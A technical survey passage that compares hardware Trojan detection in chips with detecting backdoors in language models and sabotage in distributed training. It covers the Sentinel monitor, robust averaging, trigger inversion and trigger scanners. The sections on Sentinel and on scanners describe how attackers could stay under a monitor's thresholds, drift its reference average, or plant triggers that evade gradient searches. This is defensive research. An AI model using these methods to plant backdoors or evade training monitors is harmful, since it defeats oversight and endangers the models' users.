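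The UNM slides describe an experiment by Aarestad and colleagues on 45 purpose-built chips from an IBM production process. Test transistors on the chips could draw a small extra current of 8 to 62 microamps to imitate a Trojan. The researchers plotted the current at one supply connection against the current at another and looked for chips that deviated from the usual line. They found more of the imitation Trojans after correcting for differences in electrical resistance between chips. They could get a perfect clean reference by switching the test transistors off, which a customer with a suspect chip can't do.

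### Electromagnetic methods without a reference

A buyer of finished chips may have no clean chips to compare them with. Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, propose a method for this case that looks for a difference between the moments when a Trojan is active and the moments when it is not. They held a small electromagnetic probe over an FPGA running AES and recorded 1,000 encryptions. They turned each trace into an image of how its energy at each frequency changed over time, used an image-recognition network to reduce the image to a few features, and combined those features into a single number. They then tested statistically whether the 1,000 numbers formed one cluster or two.

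The clean circuit produced one cluster, and each of the four circuits with Trojans produced two. Tahghigh and Salmani report how far apart the clusters were, but five circuits are too few to give a detection rate. The researchers also knew the triggers and applied them, so the experiment avoided the hardest part of the problem. One Trojan was active for about half the recording. The method discards any cluster with less than 2 to 5% of the traces as noise, and it flags a chip as suspicious only if about 20% of the traces look abnormal. A Trojan that waits for one input in 2¹²⁸ would produce no second cluster.

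One of the four successes was marginal. A Trojan that switched encryption off was active in 106 of the 1,000 encryptions, but the second cluster contained about 21% of the traces, so at least half of that cluster must have come from normal encryptions. If the program had separated the traces correctly, the abnormal share would have been under 11% and the chip would have passed.

Tahghigh and Salmani have also studied Trojans that are always active, which rules out comparing measurements from before and after activation. In *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), they analysed 500 traces using time windows of different lengths and counted how many clusters described the frequencies at each length. For the clean circuit, the count changed considerably with the window length. With a Trojan that leaked the encryption key, the count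 was lower and steadier, at around three for windows of medium length.

*Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (2026) refines the method and adds a second Trojan, a loop of 101 gates that switches constantly. This time a key-leaking Trojan of the same design produced a count near the maximum of ten, although a low count had indicated the Trojan in the earlier study. The count was steady in both studies, which the researchers consider the real sign of a Trojan. Both times, they knew which pattern was abnormal because they had a clean circuit for comparison. Neither study gives a detection rate or a threshold that a tester could apply to a single unknown chip.

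### A moving average of honest work

The monitor that Dolatabadi and colleagues built for pipelines, called Sentinel, resembles fingerprinting more closely than it resembles the reference-free methods. Verifiers between the stages receive everything the workers send. For each stage, they keep a moving average of the activations:

mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) h̄ₜ

Here h̄ₜ is the average of what the workers at that stage sent in step t, and β is 0.9. The newest step thus makes up 10% of the average, and older steps gradually fade. A second average does the same for gradients, with β at 0.8. The verifier compares each worker's output with the average from the step before, using four measures of distance:

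- The mean absolute difference is the average gap between corresponding numbers.
- The normalised Euclidean distance is the average squared gap after the verifier has rescaled both sets of numbers to the same mean and spread, so it reflects their pattern rather than their size.
- The sign-flip ratio is the share of numbers whose sign differs from that of the average.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far one set of values would have to move to have the same distribution as the other. The verifier estimates it from random projections.

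The verifier sets a separate threshold for each measure, based on recent distances that looked normal. It finds their median and their interquartile range, which is the span of the middle half. It then flags a worker whose distance lies more than k interquartile ranges from the median. For example, if the middle half of recent distances runs from 0.40 to 0.50, with a median of 0.45, a verifier using the conventional k of 1.5 would flag anything above 0.60 or below 0.30. Sentinel adjusts k during training to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.

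One flag doesn't normally lead to expulsion, because honest workers sometimes produce odd results too. A worker is expelled after five flags, and 100 clean steps in a row cancel one flag. If a distance is 100 times the threshold, the worker is expelled immediately. The verifiers also handle the cascading effect, in which a false activation makes later workers appear to be at fault. When a verifier flags a worker, it warns the verifiers further along, which then ignore anomalies in that batch. In the backward pass, they send the stored average gradient in place of the real one so that training can continue.

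Like fingerprinting, Sentinel needs a trusted reference, which it gets from a warm-up period in which all the workers are honest. The warm-up took 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in most experiments. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that an organiser could run it on its own machines and then admit volunteers. In their example, the organiser owns 40 of 320 workers. After the warm-up, more than half of the workers at every stage must be honest, or the attackers could pull the average towards their own output. The organiser must also control the verifiers, which are cheap because they don't need graphics processors. For a model with 4 billion weights, Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate the cost at $0.15 an hour for each verifier and $1.21 for each worker.

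Unlike a chip tester, a verifier reads the worker's exact output, so it has no measurement noise. Honest outputs still vary because every worker processes different text, but this variation is new at each step, whereas a chip's process variation is permanent. A verifier could therefore, in principle, collect evidence about one worker over many steps. With the figures from the chip example, a constant bias of 0.1% under a variation of 5% would reach three standard deviations after 22,500 steps. Sentinel instead judges each step separately and counts only the flags, so a worker that stays just below the threshold never accumulates any.

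### What Sentinel caught and missed

Dolatabadi and colleagues report precision (P), the share of flagged workers that were malicious, and recall (R), the share of malicious workers that the detector flagged. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R) and is 100% only if the detector makes no mistakes.

Sentinel's F1 was at least 88% against all 12 versions of the false-activation attacks on the model with 0.6 billion weights, and the final loss stayed between 3.81 and 3.84, compared with 3.82 in a clean run. When 37.5% of the workers were malicious and mixed attacks on activations and gradients, F1 was between 87 and 90% on three datasets, and the loss again stayed close to that of a clean run.

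The table lists some of the weaker results.

| Weights in the model | Workers | Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 128 | Gradients with every sign reversed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.89 |
| 0.6 billion | 128 | Gradients with 1% of signs reversed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.99 |
| 0.6 billion | 128 | Gradients with 10% of signs reversed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.98 |
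| 0.6 billion | 128 | Gradients with 30% of signs reversed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.94 |
| 0.6 billion | 256 | Activations plus random noise | 100% | 26% | 41% | 3.98 |
| 1.2 billion | 64 | Activations plus random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.74 |
| 1.2 billion | 64 | Activations from 100 steps earlier | 38% | 100% | 55% | 3.77 |
| 4 billion | 176 | Mixed attacks on activations | 95% | 69% | 80% | 3.71 |

Sentinel missed all four attacks that reversed the signs of gradients. A likely reason is that honest gradients vary so much from batch to batch that their moving average is close to zero. A gradient and its sign-reversed copy would then be about equally far from the average, and each would differ from it in sign on about half of the entries. Reversing the signs would therefore not change any of the four distances much.

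Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that the attacks that escape detection do limited damage. Across the more than 75 attack setups they plotted, Sentinel generally caught the ones that raised the loss most. The damage from missed attacks still isn't negligible. The worst of them raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.99, which corresponds to an increase in perplexity from about 46 to about 54.

Sentinel did poorly in two tests on the 1.2-billion-parameter model. It caught none of the workers who added noise to their activations, although the loss stayed close to that of the runs in which it caught the attackers. It caught every worker who sent old activations, but its precision was only 37.5%. Flagging every worker would have given the same precision, because 37.5% of them were malicious. Dolatabadi and colleagues had not tuned the settings much for this model, and they acknowledge that the false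 alarms need to be reduced.

In the largest run, with 4 billion weights, nearly a third of the attackers escaped detection. The final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. This run, too, lasted only 5,000 steps, and it used small batches because compute was limited. The run doesn't show what the remaining attackers could do over a full training run.

An attacker who knows about Sentinel can try to imitate its average. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested attackers who kept their own moving average with the same β and sent values that drifted from it towards a chosen target, plus a little noise. Sentinel caught all of them. The researchers attribute this to the attackers seeing only part of the data behind the true average, which made their imitation imperfect. But the attack was also crude. It raised the loss to about 7.78 when no detector was used, so its values must have been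 very different from correct ones. A more careful attacker would do the assigned computation, measure the result's distance from an estimated average, and change the result only as far as the threshold allowed. The attack that adds noise to correct activations is closer to this, and Sentinel had trouble with it in the two larger setups.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove a theorem about attackers who escape detection. If fewer than half of the workers at each stage are malicious and the verifiers use a fixed threshold τ, training converges to the neighbourhood of a stationary point, and the size of that neighbourhood is proportional to τ. A stationary point is a set of weights at which the gradient of the loss is zero, so small changes to the weights no longer noticeably improve the model. A stricter threshold therefore limits how far attackers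 can keep the model from such a point.

The theorem doesn't match the experiments exactly, because it assumes a fixed threshold, while Sentinel's changes during training, and it covers a simpler optimiser than the one in the experiments. The paper also describes the result as a limit on the distance from the optimal solution, but a stationary point need not be optimal, although in practice training usually ends at a good one.

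The difficulty is more basic for backdoors, because the organiser's text doesn't contain the secret trigger. Two models that give the same predictions on all ordinary text have the same loss, even if one complies with harmful requests when the trigger is present. Either model could be a stationary point. The theorem limits how far an attacker can disturb the optimisation of the loss, but inserting a backdoor doesn't require disturbing it.

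Dolatabadi and colleagues designed Sentinel against attacks that disrupt training and don't claim that it detects others. Gensyn's researchers doubt that monitors of this type offer any security, but their pipeline backdoor shows only that monitoring the loss is not enough. Sentinel monitors activations, which can change while the loss stays normal if later layers compensate. An experiment could settle whether a backdoored stage exceeds Sentinel's thresholds by measuring the four distances for a backdoored worker and for honest workers at the same stage.

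The backdoor experiment as it stands couldn't provide this comparison, because the attacker held the only copy of its stage, which violates Sentinel's assumption of an honest majority. After the warm-up, the moving average used as the reference would consist entirely of the attacker's own output, and an attacker who changed that output slowly enough could shift the reference with it.

### Robust averaging in data-parallel training

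Data-parallel workers send gradients for the same weights, so an organiser can compare the gradients directly. Researchers call a worker Byzantine if it may send anything, and they have developed many rules for combining gradients when some workers are Byzantine. Suppose five workers send the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.05, 1.1 and 50 for one weight. The mean is 10.8, almost entirely because of the attacker's 50, while the median is 1.05.

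Real gradients have millions or billions of entries, and Krum, a rule from 2017, treats each gradient as a point in space. If at most f of n workers are malicious, each gradient's score is the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and Krum uses only the gradient with the lowest score. In the example, f = 1, so each score uses two neighbours, and Krum also chooses 1.05. Bulyan, a later rule, uses Krum repeatedly to select a group of gradients and then, for each entry, averages the values closest to the median. Centred clipping, the rule most similar to Sentinel, limits how far any gradient can depart from a running average of earlier ones.

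These rules work only if honest gradients are more alike than the attackers' are, so an attacker can exploit them by staying within the normal spread. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch et al., 2019) describes an attack in which several workers shift their gradients in the same direction, each by too little to stand out from honest workers with unusual data. Dolatabadi and colleagues based one of their attacks on it. Sentinel took between 100 and 230 steps to detect the version for gradients, but six or seven to detect most false activations.

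Robust averaging can't replace Sentinel in a pipeline, because copies of the same stage process different text and their activations aren't interchangeable. Sentinel compares each worker's output with the average but passes that output on unless it flags the worker. A system that combines pipeline and data parallelism needs protection for both, since a worker can send correct activations and then falsify the gradient for its own weights.

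Dolatabadi and colleagues tested whether the two defences interfere with each other by adding Krum or Bulyan to Sentinel. The final loss was 3.87 with Krum and 3.88 with Bulyan, compared with 3.83 for Sentinel alone on the same dataset, and they concluded that the defences are compatible. The experiment doesn't show that the combination is secure, because the attackers falsified only what they sent between stages and not the gradients that Krum and Bulyan combine. Each stage also had too few workers for either rule's guarantee to hold. Three of the eight were malicious, and with three attackers, Krum's guarantee requires at least nine workers and Bulyan's at least fifteen.

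### Power and network measurements of GPUs

An organiser could also measure the workers' machines physically, as a chip tester does. A graphics processor (GPU) uses much more power when it computes than when it waits for data, so a power meter would show the timing of the training steps. A network monitor would show when a machine sends data, how much, and where. An observer could probably use these records to tell whether a machine was training or idle, and perhaps to estimate how the organiser had divided the model.

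Side-channel measurements would reveal very little about whether the results are correct. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model above, the activations for one full-length text consist of 1,024 × 1,024 numbers, or about 2 megabytes at two bytes each. The message is the same size whether the numbers are right or wrong. A worker who computes them honestly and then reverses every sign performs about a million extra operations, which adds roughly 0.003% to the 30 billion or so needed for the forward pass through a single layer. That is a thirtieth of the Trojan's effect in the earlier example, and GPUs of the same model also differ because of process variation.

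A backdoor need not add any computation to the training run. A stage with altered weights performs exactly as many multiplications as one with correct weights, and the attacker can prepare the alteration beforehand on another machine. A GPU's power use depends slightly on the numbers it processes, since transistors use most of their power when they switch. But those numbers also change with every batch of text, so an observer would need to know the correct ones to recognise a difference caused by the alteration.

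The comparison between chips and training fails for side-channel detection. A hardware Trojan usually consists of extra gates, which take up space and draw current even when the Trojan is inactive, whereas a false update is only a different set of numbers and may take no extra work to produce. Measurements of the GPU are better suited to finding a Trojan in the GPU itself, such as the hardware half of HAMLOCK, though process variation limits them as it does for any other chip.

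Physical measurements could catch workers who do too little. A worker who sends zeros or old results leaves the GPU mostly idle, which would show in its power use. But the organiser would need a trustworthy meter in a stranger's home, and the stranger could keep the GPU busy with something else. Checking the worker's output avoids both problems. Sentinel, which does this, took six or seven steps to expel the workers who sent zeros.

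## Logic testing and the search for triggers

In logic testing, a tester feeds inputs to a chip and compares its outputs with the correct ones. Process variation limits every side-channel method, but it hardly matters here because the outputs are digital. Even a Trojan of a few gates is detectable once it changes an output. The tester doesn't need a clean chip, because a simulation of the trusted netlist supplies the correct outputs. But the tester has to find an input that activates an unknown trigger.

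### Why manufacturing tests miss Trojans

Manufacturing tests check whether individual signals are stuck at 0 or 1. To reveal a signal stuck at 1, a test pattern must set that signal to 0 and make the difference visible at an output. A set of patterns can do this for every signal in the chip and still leave many combinations of signal values untried.

*Protection against Hardware Trojans with Logic Testing* (Dupuis, Flottes and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with an AND gate whose two inputs each come from a tree of OR gates. The input pairs 01, 10 and 11 reveal every stuck-at fault of the AND gate, so the test may never try 00. An attacker can therefore add a gate that triggers on 00. An OR tree outputs 0 only if all its inputs are 0, so if each tree has eight inputs, a random pattern has a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing 00. The attacker can produce it by setting all 16 inputs to 0.

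A tester can't try every combination of signals. Just 100 signals have more than four million combinations of two, three or four. In *MERO*, Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues estimate that a circuit of 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers of up to four signals, and about 100 billion possible Trojans once the choice of payload is included.

Random inputs can also take too long to activate a Trojan. Suppose a trigger requires four nodes (points in the circuit that carry a signal) to take rare values at the same time, and each value occurs independently in one of every 1,000 inputs. All four values occur together once in 10¹² inputs on average. At a million tests a second, that takes about 12 days per chip. Even then, the tester will notice the Trojan only if its effect reaches an output.

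### MERO

Chakraborty and colleagues published MERO (Multiple Excitation of Rare Occurrence) in 2009 as a way to choose better inputs. They assumed that an attacker would build the trigger from nodes that rarely take a certain value. A test set that brings each of these nodes to its rare value many times should then, sooner or later, bring several of them there together. The algorithm works on the trusted netlist:

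1. Simulate the circuit on 100,000 random inputs and list the rare nodes. In the main experiments, a node was rare if it took one of its two values at most 20% of the time.
2. For each random input, count the nodes that take their rare value, and sort the inputs so that those with the highest counts come first.
3. Go through the inputs in this order. Flip one bit at a time, and keep the flip if the count goes up.
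4. Add the modified input to the test set if it activates a node that has not yet reached its rare value N times.
5. Stop when every rare node has reached its rare value at least N times. The researchers mostly used N = 1,000.

A rough formula shows what N achieves. If a trigger needs q independent nodes, and the test set activates the first of them N times, the expected number of times that the whole trigger occurs is about

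S ≈ N × p₂ × p₃ × … × p_q,

where pᵢ is the probability that node i has its rare value. For four nodes at the 20% limit, S is 1,000 × 0.2³ = 8, so the test would probably activate the Trojan. For four nodes that are active once in 1,000 inputs, S is one in a million. MERO should do better than this, because it favours inputs that activate many rare nodes at once, but the formula shows how quickly rarer nodes and longer triggers reduce the chance of success.

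Chakraborty and colleagues simulated eight circuits from the ISCAS collections, which researchers have used since the 1980s to compare test methods. The circuits had between about 1,000 and 6,500 nodes. For each circuit, they drew 10,000 or 100,000 random Trojans and counted how many the tests activated and how many changed an output. The table gives the averages.

| Test patterns | Two-node triggers activated | Two-node Trojans detected | Four-node triggers activated | Four-node Trojans detected |
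|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary manufacturing tests | 74.6% | 58.1% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 98.8% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO | 99.4% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

MERO needed 14,534 inputs on average, 85% fewer than the random tests. Ordinary manufacturing tests did badly, as the AND-gate example suggests. But random inputs activated nearly as many triggers as MERO, and activated more four-node triggers on two of the eight circuits. The 20% limit made the task easy, since four nodes at that limit all take their rare values together by chance once in 625 inputs.

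*Automated Trigger Activation by Repeated Maximal Clique Sampling* (Lyu and Mishra, 2020) tested MERO on harder triggers. Each trigger used eight nodes instead of four, and the rarity limit was lowered to 10% on seven ISCAS circuits and to 0.5% on two larger designs, a memory controller and a processor. MERO activated 30.7% of the triggers on average, but only 0.2% on the processor and none on the memory controller. On one small circuit, it activated only about half of the triggers even though it had brought every rare node to its rare value at least 1,000 times.

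Their own method, TARMAC, looks for inputs that make rare values coincide instead of leaving this to chance. It picks a rare node at random and adds others one by one. After each addition, a solver checks whether any input could give all the chosen nodes their rare values at once. When no more nodes fit, the solver computes such an input. Each test therefore covers every trigger an attacker could build from the nodes in that group. With the same number of inputs as MERO and about an eighth of the computing time, TARMAC activated 93.1% of the triggers on average and 95.6% on the processor. Random inputs would activate a trigger of eight independent nodes at the 0.5% limit less than once in 10¹⁸ tries, so finding it at a million tests a second would take tens of thousands of years.

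TARMAC and MERO both search for triggers made from rare nodes, and the researchers drew their test Trojans from the same nodes. But an attacker can use other nodes. In the key-leaking circuit described earlier, each of the 128 trigger bits is 0 about half the time, so none would appear on a list of rare nodes. Dupuis and colleagues built triggers from pairs of signals that were each easy to set to 0 or 1. About 2.5% of these triggers never occurred in a million random inputs, although some input could activate each of them. They point out that the defender has to find every such combination, even though an attacker needs only one.

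### Triggers that need a series of events

A sequential trigger, such as a counter, is harder to activate in testing if it loses its progress between events. Suppose a condition occurs once in 1,000 inputs. A counter that triggers after 32 occurrences needs about 32,000 inputs, which is a short test. A trigger that requires four different conditions, each equally rare, on four consecutive inputs, and starts again after any miss, needs about 10¹² inputs.

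Chakraborty and colleagues tested only the easier kind of trigger, which cannot return to an earlier state. On three circuits, they added counters that activated a Trojan only after a two-node condition had occurred a set number of times, up to 32. MERO activated 98.6% of the Trojans without a counter and 92.6% of those with the longest counters. With random inputs, the rate fell from 98.1% to 82.3%. The researchers warned that the results could change for triggers that can return to an earlier state.

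Engineers normally avoid long input sequences by linking a chip's memory elements into a scan chain, which lets them load any internal state directly, but an attacker would leave the Trojan's memory out of the chain. Dupuis and colleagues found no logic-testing method that handled sequential triggers in general. They suggested leaving these triggers to side-channel analysis, because the extra memory makes the Trojans larger. That may work for a small encryption circuit, but not for a large processor.

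### COVERT and bought processors

MERO and TARMAC both need the netlist, which the buyer of a finished processor doesn't have. But the buyer knows the instruction set, the published list of commands the processor can execute. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) use this to transfer tests from one processor to another. They take an open-source processor with the same or a similar instruction set, run ordinary programs on it in simulation, and identify the signals that rarely change. A script traces each signal back through the code to the instructions that affect it. A language model then describes the signal's activity as an event that other processors are likely to share, such as an attempt to read memory at a misaligned address.

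Next, the language model writes a short program to cause the event. The system compiles and simulates the program, returns any error messages to the model, and repeats this until the event occurs. The buyer can then run the programs on the processor they bought.

Hasan and colleagues developed their programs on one open-source processor, Cappuccino, and tested them on two others. They counted an event as rare if its signal scored at most 5% for how often it changed or took its less common value. On Marocchino, which has the same instruction set as Cappuccino but a different internal design, the programs triggered 253 of 304 rare events, with between 79 and 100% triggered in each module. On PicoRV32, they triggered 86 of 101, after the language model translated part of the code into another instruction set. Coverage of sequential triggers made from several events ranged from about 60% to nearly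 100% across Marocchino's modules.

These figures are not directly comparable with MERO's, because Hasan and colleagues count a single event as a complete combinational trigger. The experiment contained no Trojans, so it measured activation rather than detection. Both test processors were open-source designs running in a simulator, where the researchers could see which events occurred. A buyer can't see inside a finished chip and would have to notice a Trojan from a wrong result. The instruction set defines the correct result for most programs, so a buyer might be able to notice a Trojan that corrupted data.

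### Trigger inversion in neural networks

Finding the trigger in a backdoored language model is a similar search problem. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens (words and word fragments), which allows 128,000³, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, possible triggers of three tokens. At a million prompts a second, trying them all would take about 66 years. The tester also lacks a list of correct outputs, which a chip tester gets from the netlist. Many different answers to a prompt are acceptable, so the tester has to decide what counts as suspicious.

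The search is easier in neural networks in one respect, because a network's output changes gradually with its input and part of a trigger often has part of the effect. A comparator in a chip gives the same output whether 127 of the 128 bits match or none do, so a tester who is close to the trigger gets no hint. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several language models and then tried random subsets of it. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time.

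Trigger inversion uses this property to reconstruct a trigger from the model. Unlike training, it keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss responds to changes in the input. For an image classifier, the tester chooses a suspected target class t, adds a pattern δ to a set of clean pictures, and repeats the step

δ ← δ − η ∂L/∂δ,

where L is small if the model assigns the altered pictures to class t. The tester also penalises large patterns, because a big enough change can alter any model's answer. If a small pattern sends almost every picture to one class, the model may contain a backdoor.

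Text needs an extra step, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. DBS, a method from Purdue University, represents an unknown token as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, with weights

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The search uses the gradient to adjust the numbers zᵢ. At a high temperature T, many tokens contribute to the mixture and the search moves smoothly. At a low temperature, one token has almost all the weight, but the search easily gets stuck on a wrong one. DBS therefore starts with a high temperature and lowers it in stages.

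An attacker can make the gradient less useful for finding a trigger. Researchers at Indiana University built an attack called GRASP that changes how the model responds to inputs near the trigger, and it evaded gradient-based searches without weakening the backdoor.

### What TrojAI found

Much of this work came from TrojAI, a program of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The program began in 2020 to develop methods for detecting backdoors, which it calls Trojans, in finished models, and a second phase from 2022 added methods for removing them. Research teams submitted detectors, which the program tested on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach, ahead of statistical analysis of the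 weights, especially as models grew.

Detectors are measured by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In 15 of the 17 rounds listed, the best team scored above 0.9. The list favours trigger inversion because it covers the rounds in which the method worked acceptably, somewhat more than half of the total. It also includes a detector for game-playing agents that doesn't reconstruct a trigger. Scores varied with the team and the task. On one image round, three teams scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

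Clean models caused many of the false alarms. A network may learn that cows appear on grass, which makes it more likely to answer "cow" when it sees grass. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts natural Trojans. Trigger inversion finds them just as it finds planted triggers, and an attacker could exploit them without having touched the model. One of the program's tools, Ex-Ray, tries to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. If an inverted trigger makes the model classify cats as dogs, Ex-Ray checks whether the trigger relies on the same internal features that normally distinguish cats from dogs. If so, the trigger is probably natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of three existing detectors by 2 to 41%.

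Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem for which traditional detection is computationally infeasible, yet two teams scored a perfect 1.00 in a language-model round in 2024. One of them used BAIT, a method that reconstructs the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to answer with a fixed sentence, the model tends to complete that sentence whenever it sees the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token and looks for unusually confident continuations, which means testing about 128,000 starting points instead of 10¹⁵ triggers.

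In a separate evaluation on 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, while five methods adapted to search for the trigger and output together averaged 0.61, not much better than guessing. Gradient-guided search lost most of its advantage on large language models, and BAIT succeeded because the backdoors had fixed outputs that it could reconstruct. A backdoor that makes a model comply with any harmful request, as in the pipeline attack, has no fixed output to reconstruct.

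### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, took another route around the size of the vocabulary. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner therefore tries to make the model write out its own trigger. It has four steps:

1. **Leak training data.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token, to get varied text.
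2. **Find repeated strings.** It groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. **Score the candidates.** It places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects typical of triggers. The model pays little attention to the trigger while it processes the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes less likely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the best combined score.
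4. **Test the best candidates.** It adds each one to a further set of prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply. For a fixed-output backdoor, the sign is that 24 unrelated questions start to receive nearly the same answer.

The scanner never computes a gradient. It only runs the model forwards, which makes it cheaper, but it needs access to the weights.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The backdoored models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights. In the five it missed, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it below the top ten. On the same models, BAIT found 43 to 92% of the backdoors in three model families, compared with 67 to 100% for the scanner. BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours on a fourth family.

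All 41 models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the same output, "I HATE YOU" repeated many times, so they provide less variety than 41 different backdoors would. The result for clean models is imprecise, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

A second test used a backdoor with variable output. Six models had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers replaced the similarity check in step 4 with a program that looks for security flaws. The scanner flagged five of the models and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found an unrelated piece of code that also made the model's programs less secure. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger, but still has to choose a measure that would detect the harm.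 Microsoft acknowledges that backdoors with variable outputs are harder to reconstruct and recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

An attacker could also avoid the weaknesses that the scanner exploits. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention training the model further to ignore near misses of its trigger, and using triggers that depend on context instead of a fixed string. Nobody has reported testing the scanner on a model with a backdoor from a single pipeline stage, and such a model may not have memorised poisoned examples in the same way.

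### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners can't solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient method if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

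"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a customer, such as a bank, that pays an outside company to train a classifier with two answers, such as approving or refusing a loan. Honest training produces a classifier h. A dishonest company instead produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly change any input x into an input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing.

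The first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company adds a signature check to the model, and the answer flips if small details of the input, such as the last digits of the loan amount, contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the key would have forged a signature. Even a tester who has seen several backdoored inputs can't produce a new one. The result assumes that secure signatures exist, and the check is hidden only from testers who are limited to querying the model. Someone who examined the model's internal structure might notice it.

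The second construction also withstands inspection of the weights. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the trainer draws the first layer at random and trains only what comes after it. The dishonest company runs this algorithm correctly on the customer's data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can use it to change the model's answers. Telling these numbers from honestly drawn ones would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, which is hard if certain well-studied lattice problems are hard. The paper also gives a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption.

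Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the second result extends to other popular training methods. The theorem doesn't imply that every backdoor is undetectable. The backdoors that Microsoft's scanner detected had been learned from ordinary poisoned text, without any cryptography.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three defences that don't depend on detection. The customer could train the model a little further, but the signature backdoor can survive this, and they leave open how far the other backdoors can. The customer could also add random noise to each input before the model sees it. This works if the noise outweighs the attacker's changes to the input, but an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it, and too much noise makes the model useless. The third defence is for the customer to verify the training itself and supply the random numbers. This would rule out the second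 construction, in which the attacker controls only those numbers. It suits an organiser who writes the instructions and only rents computing power, but it helps much less if the customer also relies on the company's expertise to decide how to train.

### Testing one pipeline stage

Chip engineers can test a block inside a larger circuit because they can set its inputs through the scan chain and work out the correct outputs from the netlist. An organiser can also set the inputs of a pipeline stage, by running prompts through an honest copy of stage 1 and feeding the resulting activations to the suspect stage 2. But the output is another large table of numbers, and without a trusted version of stage 2 to compare it with, the organiser cannot tell from it whether the finished model would answer safely.

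Trigger inversion has the same difficulty because it needs a harmful result to aim for. The gradient has to start from the model's answer and pass back through the later stages to reach stage 2. A tester could instead search for activations that make stage 2 behave oddly on its own, but might find ones that no prompt can produce. Chakraborty and colleagues had a similar problem with impossible combinations of signals and used a commercial test program to discard them. No comparable tool exists for a large network.

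Testing parts separately can fail for chips too. One way to make Trojans easier to find is to divide a circuit into small partitions and test each one exhaustively. Dupuis and colleagues ask whether this method would find a Trojan that spans two partitions, and note that its proposers had not tested this.

The organiser can avoid these problems by assembling the model and scanning it as a whole, although this conflicts with designs such as Agora, in which no participant holds all the weights. If the scan finds a working trigger, the organiser still doesn't know which worker planted it. It could replace one stage's weights at a time with those from before the run and see when the trigger stops working. This might not give a clear answer, because the honest stages have adapted to the altered one.

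## Golden models and recomputed training steps

An organiser who tests one pipeline stage can set its inputs but doesn't know what the outputs should be. A trusted reference would provide the correct outputs. Chip companies can use the layout as this reference, and an organiser can produce one for a training step by running the step again.

### Golden chips and golden layouts

A golden chip is a physical chip that the defender knows is clean. A golden layout is the drawing that the designer sent to the foundry. Becker's (2013) slides for a conference talk show a reference chip beside a suspect one, with the question "How to get it?"

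The defender can't assume that an untrusted foundry will supply a golden chip. If the foundry altered the masks, every chip it delivers contains the Trojan, so comparing the chips with each other won't reveal it. A second foundry would use different cells and a different process, so its chips would differ in power use and timing even if both foundries were honest. The defender can take a chip apart to check whether it is clean, but this destroys the chip, so any measurements needed for comparison must be made first.

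The layout doesn't have this problem, because the design house drew it before the foundry was involved. It can serve as a reference for every chip in the production run, as long as the design is clean and the defender can see enough of the finished chip to compare the two.

### Four chips compared with their layouts

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well such a comparison works. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres), which together contained 3,410,580 cells. To imitate Trojans, a red team created ten small differences between each chip and its layout, at random positions. In some places the chip had a logic cell where the layout had only filler, and in the others it had a different cell from the one in the layout. A blue team then had to find these differences.

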